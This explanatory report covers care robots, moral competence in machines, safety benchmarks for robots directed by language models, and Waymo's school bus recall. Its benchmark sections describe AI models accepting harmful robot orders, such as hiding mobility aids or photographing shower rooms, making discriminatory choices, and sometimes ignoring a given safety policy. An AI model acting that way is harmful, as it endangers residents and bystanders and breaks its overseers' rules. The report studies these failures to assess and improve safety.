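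The International Federation of Robotics' *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026) describes a pilot in two care homes. Staff took a two-day course, then used the robots at least two or three times a week, in sessions of 10 to 30 minutes with one resident or a group of up to five. A member of staff started each session and stayed throughout. Many residents enjoyed the sessions, which sometimes got them talking to each other, and one resident said he had grown attached to the robot.

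The pilot found no measurable reduction in workload, and staff often had to spend extra time. A 20-minute conversation between a resident and Navel takes 20 minutes of a carer's time, and the carer could have had the conversation instead. Navel cannot move around on its own, and staff also wanted faster replies and more reliable speech recognition. The provider's own institute studied the pilot, and the account gives no comparison group, so the reports of happier residents are weak evidence. The workload finding is more convincing, since a robotics trade body had little reason to publish it unless it was true.

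Similar problems have come up in Japan, which has tried harder than most countries to get robots into care homes. By the 2018 financial year, 36 of its 47 prefectures subsidised the robots, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). But Vogt and König, in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, found during fieldwork in 2019 that homes were introducing them only reluctantly. That fits the more recent figures on daily use, which show that bed sensors are used far more than transfer aids.

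Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes James Wright, an ethnographer who studied care robots in Japan and wrote *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), who observed that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to fetch them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them during use, clean them and put them away. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) gives a recent example, in which the humanoid robot Pepper led an exercise class while a handler beside it did the same movements.

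The effect on workload depends on all of this extra work, not just on how fast the robot performs its main task. Suppose two carers can move a resident by hand in three minutes, which takes six minutes of staff time. With a lifting machine, one carer can do it alone but needs eight minutes, including fetching the machine and fitting the strap. Each transfer then takes two more minutes of staff time. The machine may still be worth buying because it protects the carers' backs, but it would not let the home manage with fewer staff.

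Even AIREC has had a fairly limited role outside the laboratory. The Japan Science and Technology Agency reports that researchers installed it in a nursing facility to test some of its exercise and conversation functions. These are much safer than lifting, and a far cheaper machine could probably do them.

Research on humanoids for older people is extensive but mostly small in scale. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, a March 2026 review by Cui, Li and colleagues, found 59 studies. Encouragingly, 83% took place in real-world settings, but 58% had 25 people or fewer. A trial that splits 160 people into two equal groups has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With 25 people, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance. Small studies can still show what annoys people about a robot, but they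 can rarely establish that it helps.

### The case for using them anyway

Supporters of care robots can accept all of this and still argue that a robot can be worth having without replacing a carer. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't justify routine use, but they consider some supervised uses promising enough to test further. For people with moderate to severe dementia, they suggest 20- to 30-minute sessions with PARO and trained staff, two or three times a week for at least ten weeks. One-to-one sessions would take roughly an hour of staff time per resident each week, so a fair trial would compare the robot with an extra hour of human company as well as with usual care.

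The reply is stronger when no carer is available. Brenda Marquis told O'Brien that she and her husband had struggled to find enough home care. Their robot has taken over hours of her own daily work and allowed her to leave the flat, without displacing a paid carer. Even unreliable reminders to drink may be better than none, provided nobody relies on the robot for something dangerous to miss, such as insulin.

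Some people also prefer a machine to a human helper. The man who drew up the list of feeding problems with Nanavati and colleagues had for a long time let only his mother feed him, and otherwise went without food. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Most users of the arm rated it above human carers for independence and control, which a count of successful bites doesn't measure.

However, only 2 of the 34 trials in Kim and Jeon's review took place in homes or the community, where the need is greatest, and the effects there were smaller and less consistent than in institutions. Researchers could learn more by giving robots to some people on a waiting list for home carers and comparing them with others on the list. The shortage of carers could also change. O'Brien attributes the American shortage to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads, so the availability of carers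 depends partly on how much people are willing to pay them.

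## What moral competence consists of, and how far AI models have it

A robot that looks after someone because no carer is available will sometimes face moral questions that a carer would have settled. Its designers can answer some of them in advance, but the robot must decide the rest itself, and how well it does so depends on its moral competence. Robots now have more of these questions to decide because engineers let large AI models choose a robot's next action from a camera image and a spoken request.

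### Five elements

In an influential account, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz name five elements that a morally competent robot would need: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgement (with the emotion that often goes with it), moral decision and action, and moral communication. The list covers what ordinary people expect of one another, and they think people will expect at least some of it from robots. They don't claim that it defines "true" moral competence.

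Suppose a woman is at home with a care robot after a hip operation. At two in the morning she wakes in severe pain and asks the robot for two more tablets than her prescription allows.

The robot needs norms before it can use any of the other elements. Here, these include following the prescription, relieving pain and respecting an adult's wishes about her own body. People's norms depend on context, so the limit on tablets doesn't apply to a request for water. They also change, and yesterday's limit no longer applies if the nurse raised the dose that afternoon. They form a loose hierarchy, from concrete rules ("two tablets every six hours") to broad values such as her health, and their order can shift with the situation. According to Malle and Scheutz in *Learning How to Behave*, nobody could program this whole network of norms in advance, so robots will have to learn the norms of the places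 where they work.

A moral vocabulary includes words for norms ("forbidden", "fair"), for breaking them ("reckless", "on purpose") and for responding when someone does ("blame", "excuse"). Without it, the robot could not tell whether the woman was saying that the day carer forgot her last dose or withheld it. The philosopher André Schmiljun asks in *Robot Morality* (2017) why a machine would need human words for this when binary code is more precise. The robot may not need them for its internal calculations, but it needs them to understand the woman and her nurse, who speak English.

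Judgement starts with noticing that something violates a norm. Deciding whether anyone deserves blame also requires knowing who caused it, whether they meant to, and what they could have done differently. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. About 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt suggests theft, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests an accident. The robot has a similar problem if the packet holds fewer tablets than it should. The woman may have taken some early, in which case two more would be even more dangerous, or someone may have miscounted.

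Malle and Scheutz doubt that the robot needs emotions to judge such matters well, because people can make moral judgements without much emotion. Its lack of emotion may show in how it speaks, though. If it flatly told her that she had exceeded her allowance, that would be unkind, even though it was accurate.

Decision and action are harder to program than they look. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, demonstrates this by repairing a robot's rules one at a time. Applied to the woman's request, the first rule might be to bring tablets when she asks for them. To prevent an overdose, the designer adds a list of forbidden actions. The robot now refuses, but it may then do nothing while she lies in pain, so the designer forbids doing nothing as well and tells the robot to pick the best action that remains:

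chosen action = the action a in A, but not in F, with the highest U(a)

Here A is the set of actions open to the robot, F is the set of forbidden actions, and U(a) measures how well action a serves the robot's goals. If the robot can give the tablets, call the nurse or do nothing, the formula selects calling the nurse. But if the line to the nurse is down, the robot can only give the tablets or do nothing. Both are forbidden, so the formula selects no action.

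The designer could tell the robot to ignore F in that case and take the action with the highest U. But U may count things that shouldn't matter. Scheutz describes a robot that finds a badly wounded person and, depending on how it counts the energy it would use, either carries them to hospital or calls for help and waits. In Scheutz's own version of the medication case, the drug would be harmless and the only obstacle is that the robot must consult a supervisor who cannot be reached. Some human carers would give the drug and justify themselves afterwards. If the drug would be an overdose, a good carer would probably look for an action that the designer never put in A, such as ringing an out-of-hours pharmacist.

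The robot also has to explain itself. People expect reasons for an intentional act and causes for an accident. If the robot refuses to give a patient her tablets, it should say that the dose could harm her. If it drops them behind the bed, it should say that its grip slipped. It may also have to tell the nurse that the day carer missed a dose. Malle and Scheutz expect this to be awkward, because people see robots as low in status and may not welcome their criticism.

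A machine can have some of these abilities without the others, which Malle and Scheutz consider an advantage because designers can fit the abilities to the job. Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, doubts that they can be separated so easily. He agrees that robots need moral competence but regards it as only the thinking side of morality. He thinks a robot also needs a moral orientation (the principles it prefers to act on), which he links to emotion.

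### Built-in and exercised morality

A locked dispenser that releases two tablets every six hours would also have refused the woman, though it has none of the five elements. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), call this operational morality, in which the designers and users have done the moral thinking and the machine carries out the result. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to a situation's moral features itself. Scheutz uses the philosopher James Moor's similar distinction between "implicit" ethical agents, which have precautions built into their design, and "explicit" ones, which can reason about ethical information.

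Built-in morality is easy to inspect, and it works as long as the designers have foreseen the situation. Scheutz gives everyday examples of its failures. A cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up and frightens it, and the cat sprains an ankle jumping off. A delivery robot in a factory stops abruptly as a precaution when a worker comes near, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and is injured.

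Engineers have traditionally built most of a driverless taxi's morality into its path planning as penalties. End-to-end systems are harder to classify, because a car that has learned from human drivers to give cyclists room isn't following a rule an engineer wrote, but it isn't reasoning about the cyclist's safety either. An engineer can read a written rule, and a supervisor can question a machine that reasons in words, although its explanation may not match what it did. Testing may be the only way to find out about a learned habit. Schmiljun repeats a warning that systems which learn morality from experience can also pick up prejudices about skin colour or race.

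### What a driver needs and what a carer needs

| Element | Driver | Carer |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Traffic law and local customs, most of which engineers can write down | Care plans, house rules and each person's habits and wishes |
| Vocabulary | Enough to follow a police officer's order or a passenger's complaint | Enough to follow a quarrel, a confession or a request to keep something secret |
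| Judgement | Who has priority, and who might do something dangerous | Whether "no" means refusal, confusion or pain |
| Decision and action | Fractions of a second, with few options | Often several minutes, with many options |
| Communication | Indicators, brake lights and a few phrases | A large part of the job |

A driver mainly needs norms and the ability to act on them. Someone has to decide who was to blame for a crash, but it doesn't have to be the car. Drivers also have little time to deliberate. In another of Scheutz's examples, a boy runs in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid him only by swerving into a parked car with someone inside. The designers have to work out the right response beforehand, so this is again a question of built-in morality and of how driving software ranks its rules.

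A carer needs all five elements. Malle and Scheutz are fairly optimistic about this, and give home care for older people as an example of a manageable set of contexts and norms. That seems right for the rooms and the daily routine, but less so for the person being cared for. A robot may learn within a week that a resident takes her pills with yoghurt, but need much longer to learn that she says she is fine when she isn't.

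### Does a machine need these abilities, and could it have them?

Malle and Scheutz (2014) argue in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* that any robot that works with, looks after or helps people must have moral competence. Scheutz gives the main argument, which is that designers cannot foresee every situation, and almost any everyday decision can become one where somebody may get hurt. Robots without moral reasoning will therefore cause harm they could have avoided or reduced. Scheutz also thinks banning autonomous robots is unrealistic.

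This claim is convincing for a machine that spends the night alone with a patient. Taken literally, though, it also covers a standing aid, which wouldn't make anyone safer by weighing up values while lifting a resident. The claim is also weak for driving, since nothing suggests that Waymo's low crash rates are related to an ability to assign blame or apologise.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reply in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that preventing harm requires machines to be safe, not moral. On this view, designers should restrict the machine's task and leave moral decisions to people. This approach suits bed sensors, laundry robots, locked dispensers and vehicles that drive only within set operating conditions.

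But if the robot's task is restricted, a person has to deal with the woman's request, so the arrangement works only if that person can be reached at two in the morning. The robot also needs to recognise that her request is outside its task. Her words alone may not show this, since "Can I have two more?" is harmless if she means biscuits. So even a restricted robot needs some ability to spot a moral question, unless its task is so narrow that none can arise.

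Other philosophers doubt that a machine could be morally competent at all. In *Can robots be responsible moral agents? And why should we care?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey argues that robots lack the biological basis of moral concern, and that people should keep them out of roles that call for moral judgement. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow argues that moral decisions are personal, in that it matters who makes them, and that a machine is not the kind of being that can take responsibility for its decisions.

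Malle and Scheutz have a good reply to the view that moral competence requires feeling. A person who feels other people's pain and still acts cruelly is failing morally, so feeling isn't enough. And if a robot reliably chose actions that reduced pain, few people would insist that it wasn't acting morally. Malle and Scheutz think people will look for signs of caring in what the robot does, such as attending to someone and giving that person priority.

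This reply seems sufficient for driving, since a cyclist wants the taxi to leave her enough room and doesn't need its sympathy. In care, it answers only part of the objection. The woman with the painful hip mostly needs somebody to deal with the pain, and a robot that did this well would meet most of her need. But a dying man who asks for company may want someone to whom his death matters, and better behaviour from the robot cannot give him that. Sparrow's point about standing behind a decision also raises the problem of who is responsible for harm, in both driving and care.

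Schmiljun objects that Malle says too little about emotion and treats moral competence like software that one can simply install. Yet he also concludes that if a robot had all five elements, we would have to accept it as a person. He quotes Sparrow's test, by which machines will be people when letting one "die" poses the same moral dilemma as letting a human being die. If Schmiljun is right, a fully competent care robot might have claims of its own, including a claim against working every night without pay. A robot with only some of the elements would raise this problem less sharply, and such robots are the only kind anyone can build at present. *Learning How to Behave* calls the moral competence of robots at the time of writing "at best rudimentary".

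In practice, Sharkey agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots should stay out of morally demanding roles. They therefore disagree with Malle and Scheutz mainly about robots that companies put in those roles anyway. For those robots, it is worth measuring how much moral competence the underlying AI models have.

### Asking chatbots to approve harmful orders

A language model that directs a robot usually doesn't control the motors itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model processes video, talks to people and plans the steps. The reasoning model then sends each step to an action model, which turns images and instructions into movement. Most tests of moral competence cover only the reasoning model.

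Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the cameras saw, then had it rate each task on a list as acceptable or unacceptable. Of the 31 harmful tasks on the list, HuggingChat (running Llama 2) accepted 10, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's CoPilot (GPT-4) accepted 1.

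All four models accepted an order to put people's mobility aids out of reach, which was CoPilot's only failure of this kind. Azeem and colleagues point out that many wheelchair users compare breaking their chair to breaking their legs. A robot in a care home might also be given this order by someone who means no harm. A carer who moves a walking frame into the corner to mop the floor does much the same thing, and whether it is wrong depends on whether she asked first and brings the frame back. The prompt did not say that the owner had given permission, so a competent assistant would have asked.

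The chatbots judged tasks better when they were named in moral terms than when the acts were described. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In Malle and Scheutz's terms, the chatbots had the moral vocabulary but did not reliably recognise what it applied to. They also rejected fewer harmful tasks when Azeem and colleagues asked them to rate only whether each task was feasible, and not whether it was acceptable. People giving orders to a robot don't usually remind it to consider whether the order is acceptable.

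The same researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for discrimination. When GPT-3.5 chose a robot's facial expression, it picked pity for blind people, sadness for paralysed people, and happiness or a neutral face for most others. When it chose which of two people to ask to cook dinner, it nearly always picked the one without a disability. This behaviour in a care robot would not injure anyone, but it would keep reminding disabled residents that less was expected of them.

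Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails on a single harmful task, much as engineers would ground an aircraft after a critical part failed in its first tests. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model should control a robot, but it doesn't measure how often the model would go wrong. They ran the safety test only once per condition, and no robot moved. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence about the current ones. The method is still useful, and the instruction about mobility aids would be worth including in any new test.

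### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has built a series of larger tests named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, which has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. "Semantic safety" means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they are for. For example, a collision sensor that can stop a robot's arm from hitting a child cannot detect that the cup in the robot's hand is too hot for the child to hold.

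Sermanet and colleagues also gave robots "constitutions", or lists of rules to follow, and used AI to amend them when a rule gave a bad result in an imagined case. For example, a rule against handing anyone a knife might become a rule about offering the handle first. The amendments tended to make the rules more general and could bring them closer to the benchmark's answers. This approach mixes built-in and exercised morality, because people can read the rules but the model interprets them in each situation.

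The second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which Google DeepMind described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), has three parts: written scenarios based on injury reports, pictures paired with limits on what a particular robot may do, and generated videos of developing accidents. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes sample questions, such as which injury is most likely in a scene and how severe it would be after a given action. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes the aim as testing knowledge of common-sense facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift.

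*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarises results in which every major model had a constraint violation rate of at least 30% when it had to combine the limits of a robot's body, the physics and the picture. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer versions of all three have since been released. A model may have learned that heavy things are dangerous to lift and still direct an arm rated for two kilograms to pick up a full casserole dish.

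In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the test measures whether a model refuses to start unsafe movements, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what the woman's robot would need than the ability to name the most likely injury. The company reports that the new model follows safety limits better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear.

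However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the models for safety-critical work such as healthcare and transportation, which rules out both care robots and self-driving vehicles. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". That is a reasonable precaution for a general-purpose product, but it also means that a good ASIMOV score cannot replace the safety case for a particular robot in a particular home. Similarly, *ARC* says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a given robot may do at a given site.

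### When values conflict

Most of the ASIMOV questions are about injury, but a carer's hardest decisions are often about other things. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 8,707 household scenes. Each scene had about seven possible actions on average, which prioritised different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches against the wall, crying. The robot could clean the floor before somebody slips, or it could try to comfort her.

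When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom chose the action that protected privacy. When the researchers told a model to put first a value that conflicted with its usual preference, it chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. With seven actions and one right answer, random guessing would be wrong about 86% of the time, so the instruction hardly helped. Han and colleagues found that models had trouble both working out which action matched a value and departing from their usual choice.

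This result is particularly worrying for care robots. A man who tells the robot that he would rather risk a fall than have it watch him in the bathroom is asking it to put privacy above safety. A model with the tendencies found in the test might well keep watching. An important limit of the test is that language models wrote both the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, and those reactions determined the right answers. The researchers checked samples by hand but did not ask any real residents what they would have wanted.

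Robots that serve several people also have to decide whom to help first. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines how robots run by language models divide scarce attention. In a care home at breakfast, a robot might have to choose between a resident who is calling loudly and one who never calls.

### From a right answer to a right action

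Suppose a written test describes a patient who asks a care robot for more tablets than her prescription allows, and a model correctly answers that the robot should refuse and call the nurse. The test has already stated the prescription, the request and the conflict between them. In the patient's bedroom, the robot would have to make out a mumbled sentence in the dark, work out how many tablets she has taken and recognise the conflict itself. It would then have to choose what to do, move safely and notice whether she is getting worse. If it gets each of five such steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even though it would score 95% on a written test of the choice alone.

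Models may also choose differently when they see a scene instead of reading about it. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in the role of an android in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with screenshots, dialogue and a memory of earlier events. Nine made significantly different choices in the game than in a text-only version of the same dilemmas. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.63 out of 1 for avoiding harm to humans without extended reasoning, and 0.59 with it.

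A video game about android liberation doesn't closely resemble work in a care home, and some of the scoring is debatable. For example, an android loses points for harmlessness if it refuses to shoot another android for information, although many people would admire the refusal. The study came out in November 2026 but used older models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. Still, the difference between the text and game results doesn't depend on who scored the choices. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that images distract models from moral decisions, and warns that most existing moral tests use only text.

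A robot can make a good decision and still carry it out badly. In 57.4% of cases, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached, compared with 20% for guessing. When it had to find when something happened in a video, such as a cup becoming full, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. Both results are advances, as Hansen and Xu say. But even a hand moving gently, at 20 centimetres a second, travels about 19 centimetres in that time, so a robot raising a patient's head would need a faster way of knowing when to stop.

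*LEASH* (2026) tests much newer models, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Its method, also called LEASH, aims to make robots directed by AI models safer, partly by giving the model a safety policy to follow. In simulation, the method cut the share of runs in which GPT-6 Astra caused harm from 11.23% to zero. Gemini 4 Argon also improved but still caused some harm, partly because it sometimes appeared to ignore the policy.

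Some of the remaining harm came from unstable movement rather than bad decisions. GPT-6 Luna still caused harm in 12.68% of simulated runs with LEASH, knocking things over and colliding with people. On the physical robot, Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of 13 runs. Both models also often failed to follow instructions. When Luna carried a drink, it planned a path around a laptop or keyboard, as a careful person would. That plan could have earned full marks on a written test, but Luna did not complete those tasks.

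GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each caused no harm in 13 runs on the physical robot and completed 11 of them safely. That is encouraging, but a model with a true harm rate as high as about 21% could plausibly complete 13 runs without causing harm.

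## Conflicting road rules and the sharing out of risk

Engineers can write down most of the norms a driver needs, but two norms can require opposite things at the same time, so the software has to rank them. A wrong ranking can go unnoticed for a long time if the norms rarely clash. This seems to have happened before Waymo's taxis began driving past school buses in 2025.

### The school bus recall

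Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stay stopped until the signals go off. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymos in Austin often slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin school district's buses, complained that the taxis treated a school bus "like a stop sign", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

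Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to stop the car getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. This is usually appropriate, since a taxi shouldn't box in a bus that is trying to pull out. A software version dated 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, when a taxi was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the taxi was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the taxi drove on to get out of the way.

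The software therefore made two mistakes. It judged that the taxi was in the bus's way, when the bus was staying put while children got on or off. It also let that judgement override the duty to stay still, which would have been wrong even if the taxi had been in the way. The second mistake was probably older. The features for priority vehicles were there before August, but the earlier predictions didn't trigger them beside a stopped school bus, so ordinary driving didn't reveal that the ranking was wrong.

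The first known case was on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

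The school district found its cases separately. Its bus drivers had not reported any, but after news of a similar incident in Atlanta, the district's police reviewed recordings from the cameras on the buses' stop arms, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November they had found 19 violations, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. The district's lawyers told Waymo in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of them had happened after the company's assurance on 5 November that it had updated the software. In one of those five, the taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

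The fix did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five taxis may not have received it yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two taxis. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January. At least one of these had a different cause. On 12 January a remote helper wrongly told a taxi that the bus's signals were not active. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, another taxi passed a bus on 25 March while children were boarding.

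On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, so the fix clearly did not end the problem. The incidents did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the agency had almost a year afterwards to collect reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

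St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. This is the company's own statement, but it fits the public record, in which the latest dated incident was on 25 March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a taxi gets one only if a camera or a police officer sees the violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. A count of how many school buses the taxis met, and how many they passed, would be better evidence.

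### Why crash rates missed it

No taxi hit a child in any of the reported school bus incidents, so none affects Waymo's injury figures. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited its record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record is very important, but it could hardly have revealed this fault. Suppose one in every 10,000 illegal passes hits a child. At 1.5 passes a week over a 36-week school year, Austin's taxis would hit one child about every 185 years.

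A success rate would not have shown much either. Peña said in January that the taxis safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If taxis illegally passed the bus in three of 3,000 encounters a week, the success rate would be 99.9%, which sounds excellent for a task where nobody has been hurt.

The stop arm protects children by letting them cross without judging what each driver will do. A seven-year-old who has learned that traffic stops for the bus may not look. A taxi that drives past with good sensors, ready to brake, is probably less dangerous than a distracted person doing the same. According to Waymo's filing, the sensors kept working fully as its taxis passed the buses. But a taxi that drives past still takes away the assurance the rule is meant to give, and the child cannot know how good its sensors are.

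Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 cases a year. At the pace of autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis would have made about 54 illegal passes in a school year, or 0.8% of the total. They did worse than other drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met the buses, but nobody has published their share. Waymo said that after the fix its cars did better than people in these situations. That may be true, but it would be a low standard to meet, because the competent and careful driver standard excludes drivers who pass buses illegally.

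Waymo dealt with two more failures of this kind in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes one recall because taxis had entered closed freeway lanes and another because they had not stayed stopped when police signalled them to. Each recall appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions. In one freeway incident, police were deliberately holding traffic back, and a taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass them. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally fine, but here the software needed to recognise that the police were ordering traffic to stay behind them, and to rank that order above making progress.

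### Rulebooks

One way to prevent such mistakes is to write the ranking down where people can check it. Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed a method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives any possible drive a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero meaning that it doesn't break it at all. The software compares drives by these scores. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, a higher-ranking rule r′ exists on which x does better:

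if r(x) > r(y), then r′(x) < r′(y) for some r′ ranked above r

Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped for a school bus and its software computes, rightly or wrongly, that the taxi is blocking the bus. The taxi can wait 40 seconds for the stop arm to fold away or drive on now.

| Rule, highest priority first | Score if it waits | Score if it drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 0 | 0 |
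| Stay stopped for a school bus | 0 | 1 |
| Do not block priority vehicles | 40 | 0 |
| Make progress | 40 | 0 |

The taxi waits because waiting does better on the school bus rule and no higher rule favours driving on. Waiting does worse on the last two rules, but both rank below the school bus rule, so the taxi would still wait if the 40 seconds became 400. If an engineer swapped the second and third rules, the taxi would drive on, which is in effect what Waymo's software did.

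A planner that adds up penalties may instead pass the bus if the wait is long enough. Suppose it assigns 100 points to passing the bus and one point to each second of blocking a priority vehicle. The taxi then waits 100 seconds before it passes. Each penalty looks reasonable on its own, and a test with a 30-second stop would not reveal the problem. An engineer could raise the penalty for passing the bus to 10,000 points, but would then have to check it against every other penalty in the system.

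If a strict order puts "keep the risk of collision as low as possible" first, the car can never set off, because any trip adds some risk. Designers therefore have to choose a level below which a risk counts as zero, and this choice can matter as much as the order of the rules. A strict order also works badly in unusual situations. If a school bus breaks down with its stop arm stuck out, a taxi that follows the rulebook will wait there until someone intervenes. A human driver would eventually get out and ask, or the bus driver would wave them past. Engineers could add an exception for broken-down buses, but then the taxi would have to judge whether a bus had broken down, and a wrong judgement could send it past children again.

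Censi and colleagues let designers leave some pairs of rules unranked. A regulator could fix the order of the most important rules and let a company fill in the rest for each city, provided that the company never reverses the regulator's order. If two unranked rules conflict, the rulebook may not determine which of two possible drives is better, and the software must choose between them in some other way.

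For many pairs of conflicting rules, the law already says which takes priority. A police officer's signal overrides a traffic light, for example. For matters of courtesy, someone has to decide the order. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues asked people to compare different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenes, to see which priorities matched their preferences. This seems a good way to find out how long a car should wait before edging round a delivery van, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the car may pass a stopped school bus, because many drivers in Austin do that despite the law.

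### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is an attempt to put careful driving into formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It starts from five principles:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
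- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first principle becomes a minimum following distance. The formula imagines a bad case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment, and then it brakes less hard:

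d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time, a the maximum possible acceleration of the car behind before it responds, b its minimum deceleration afterwards, and B the maximum possible deceleration of the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which reduces the gap needed. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

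Take two cars at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph. Suppose that the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The formula gives:

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = about 25.7 metres

That is slightly less than the 30 metres a driver would leave under the familiar two-second rule.

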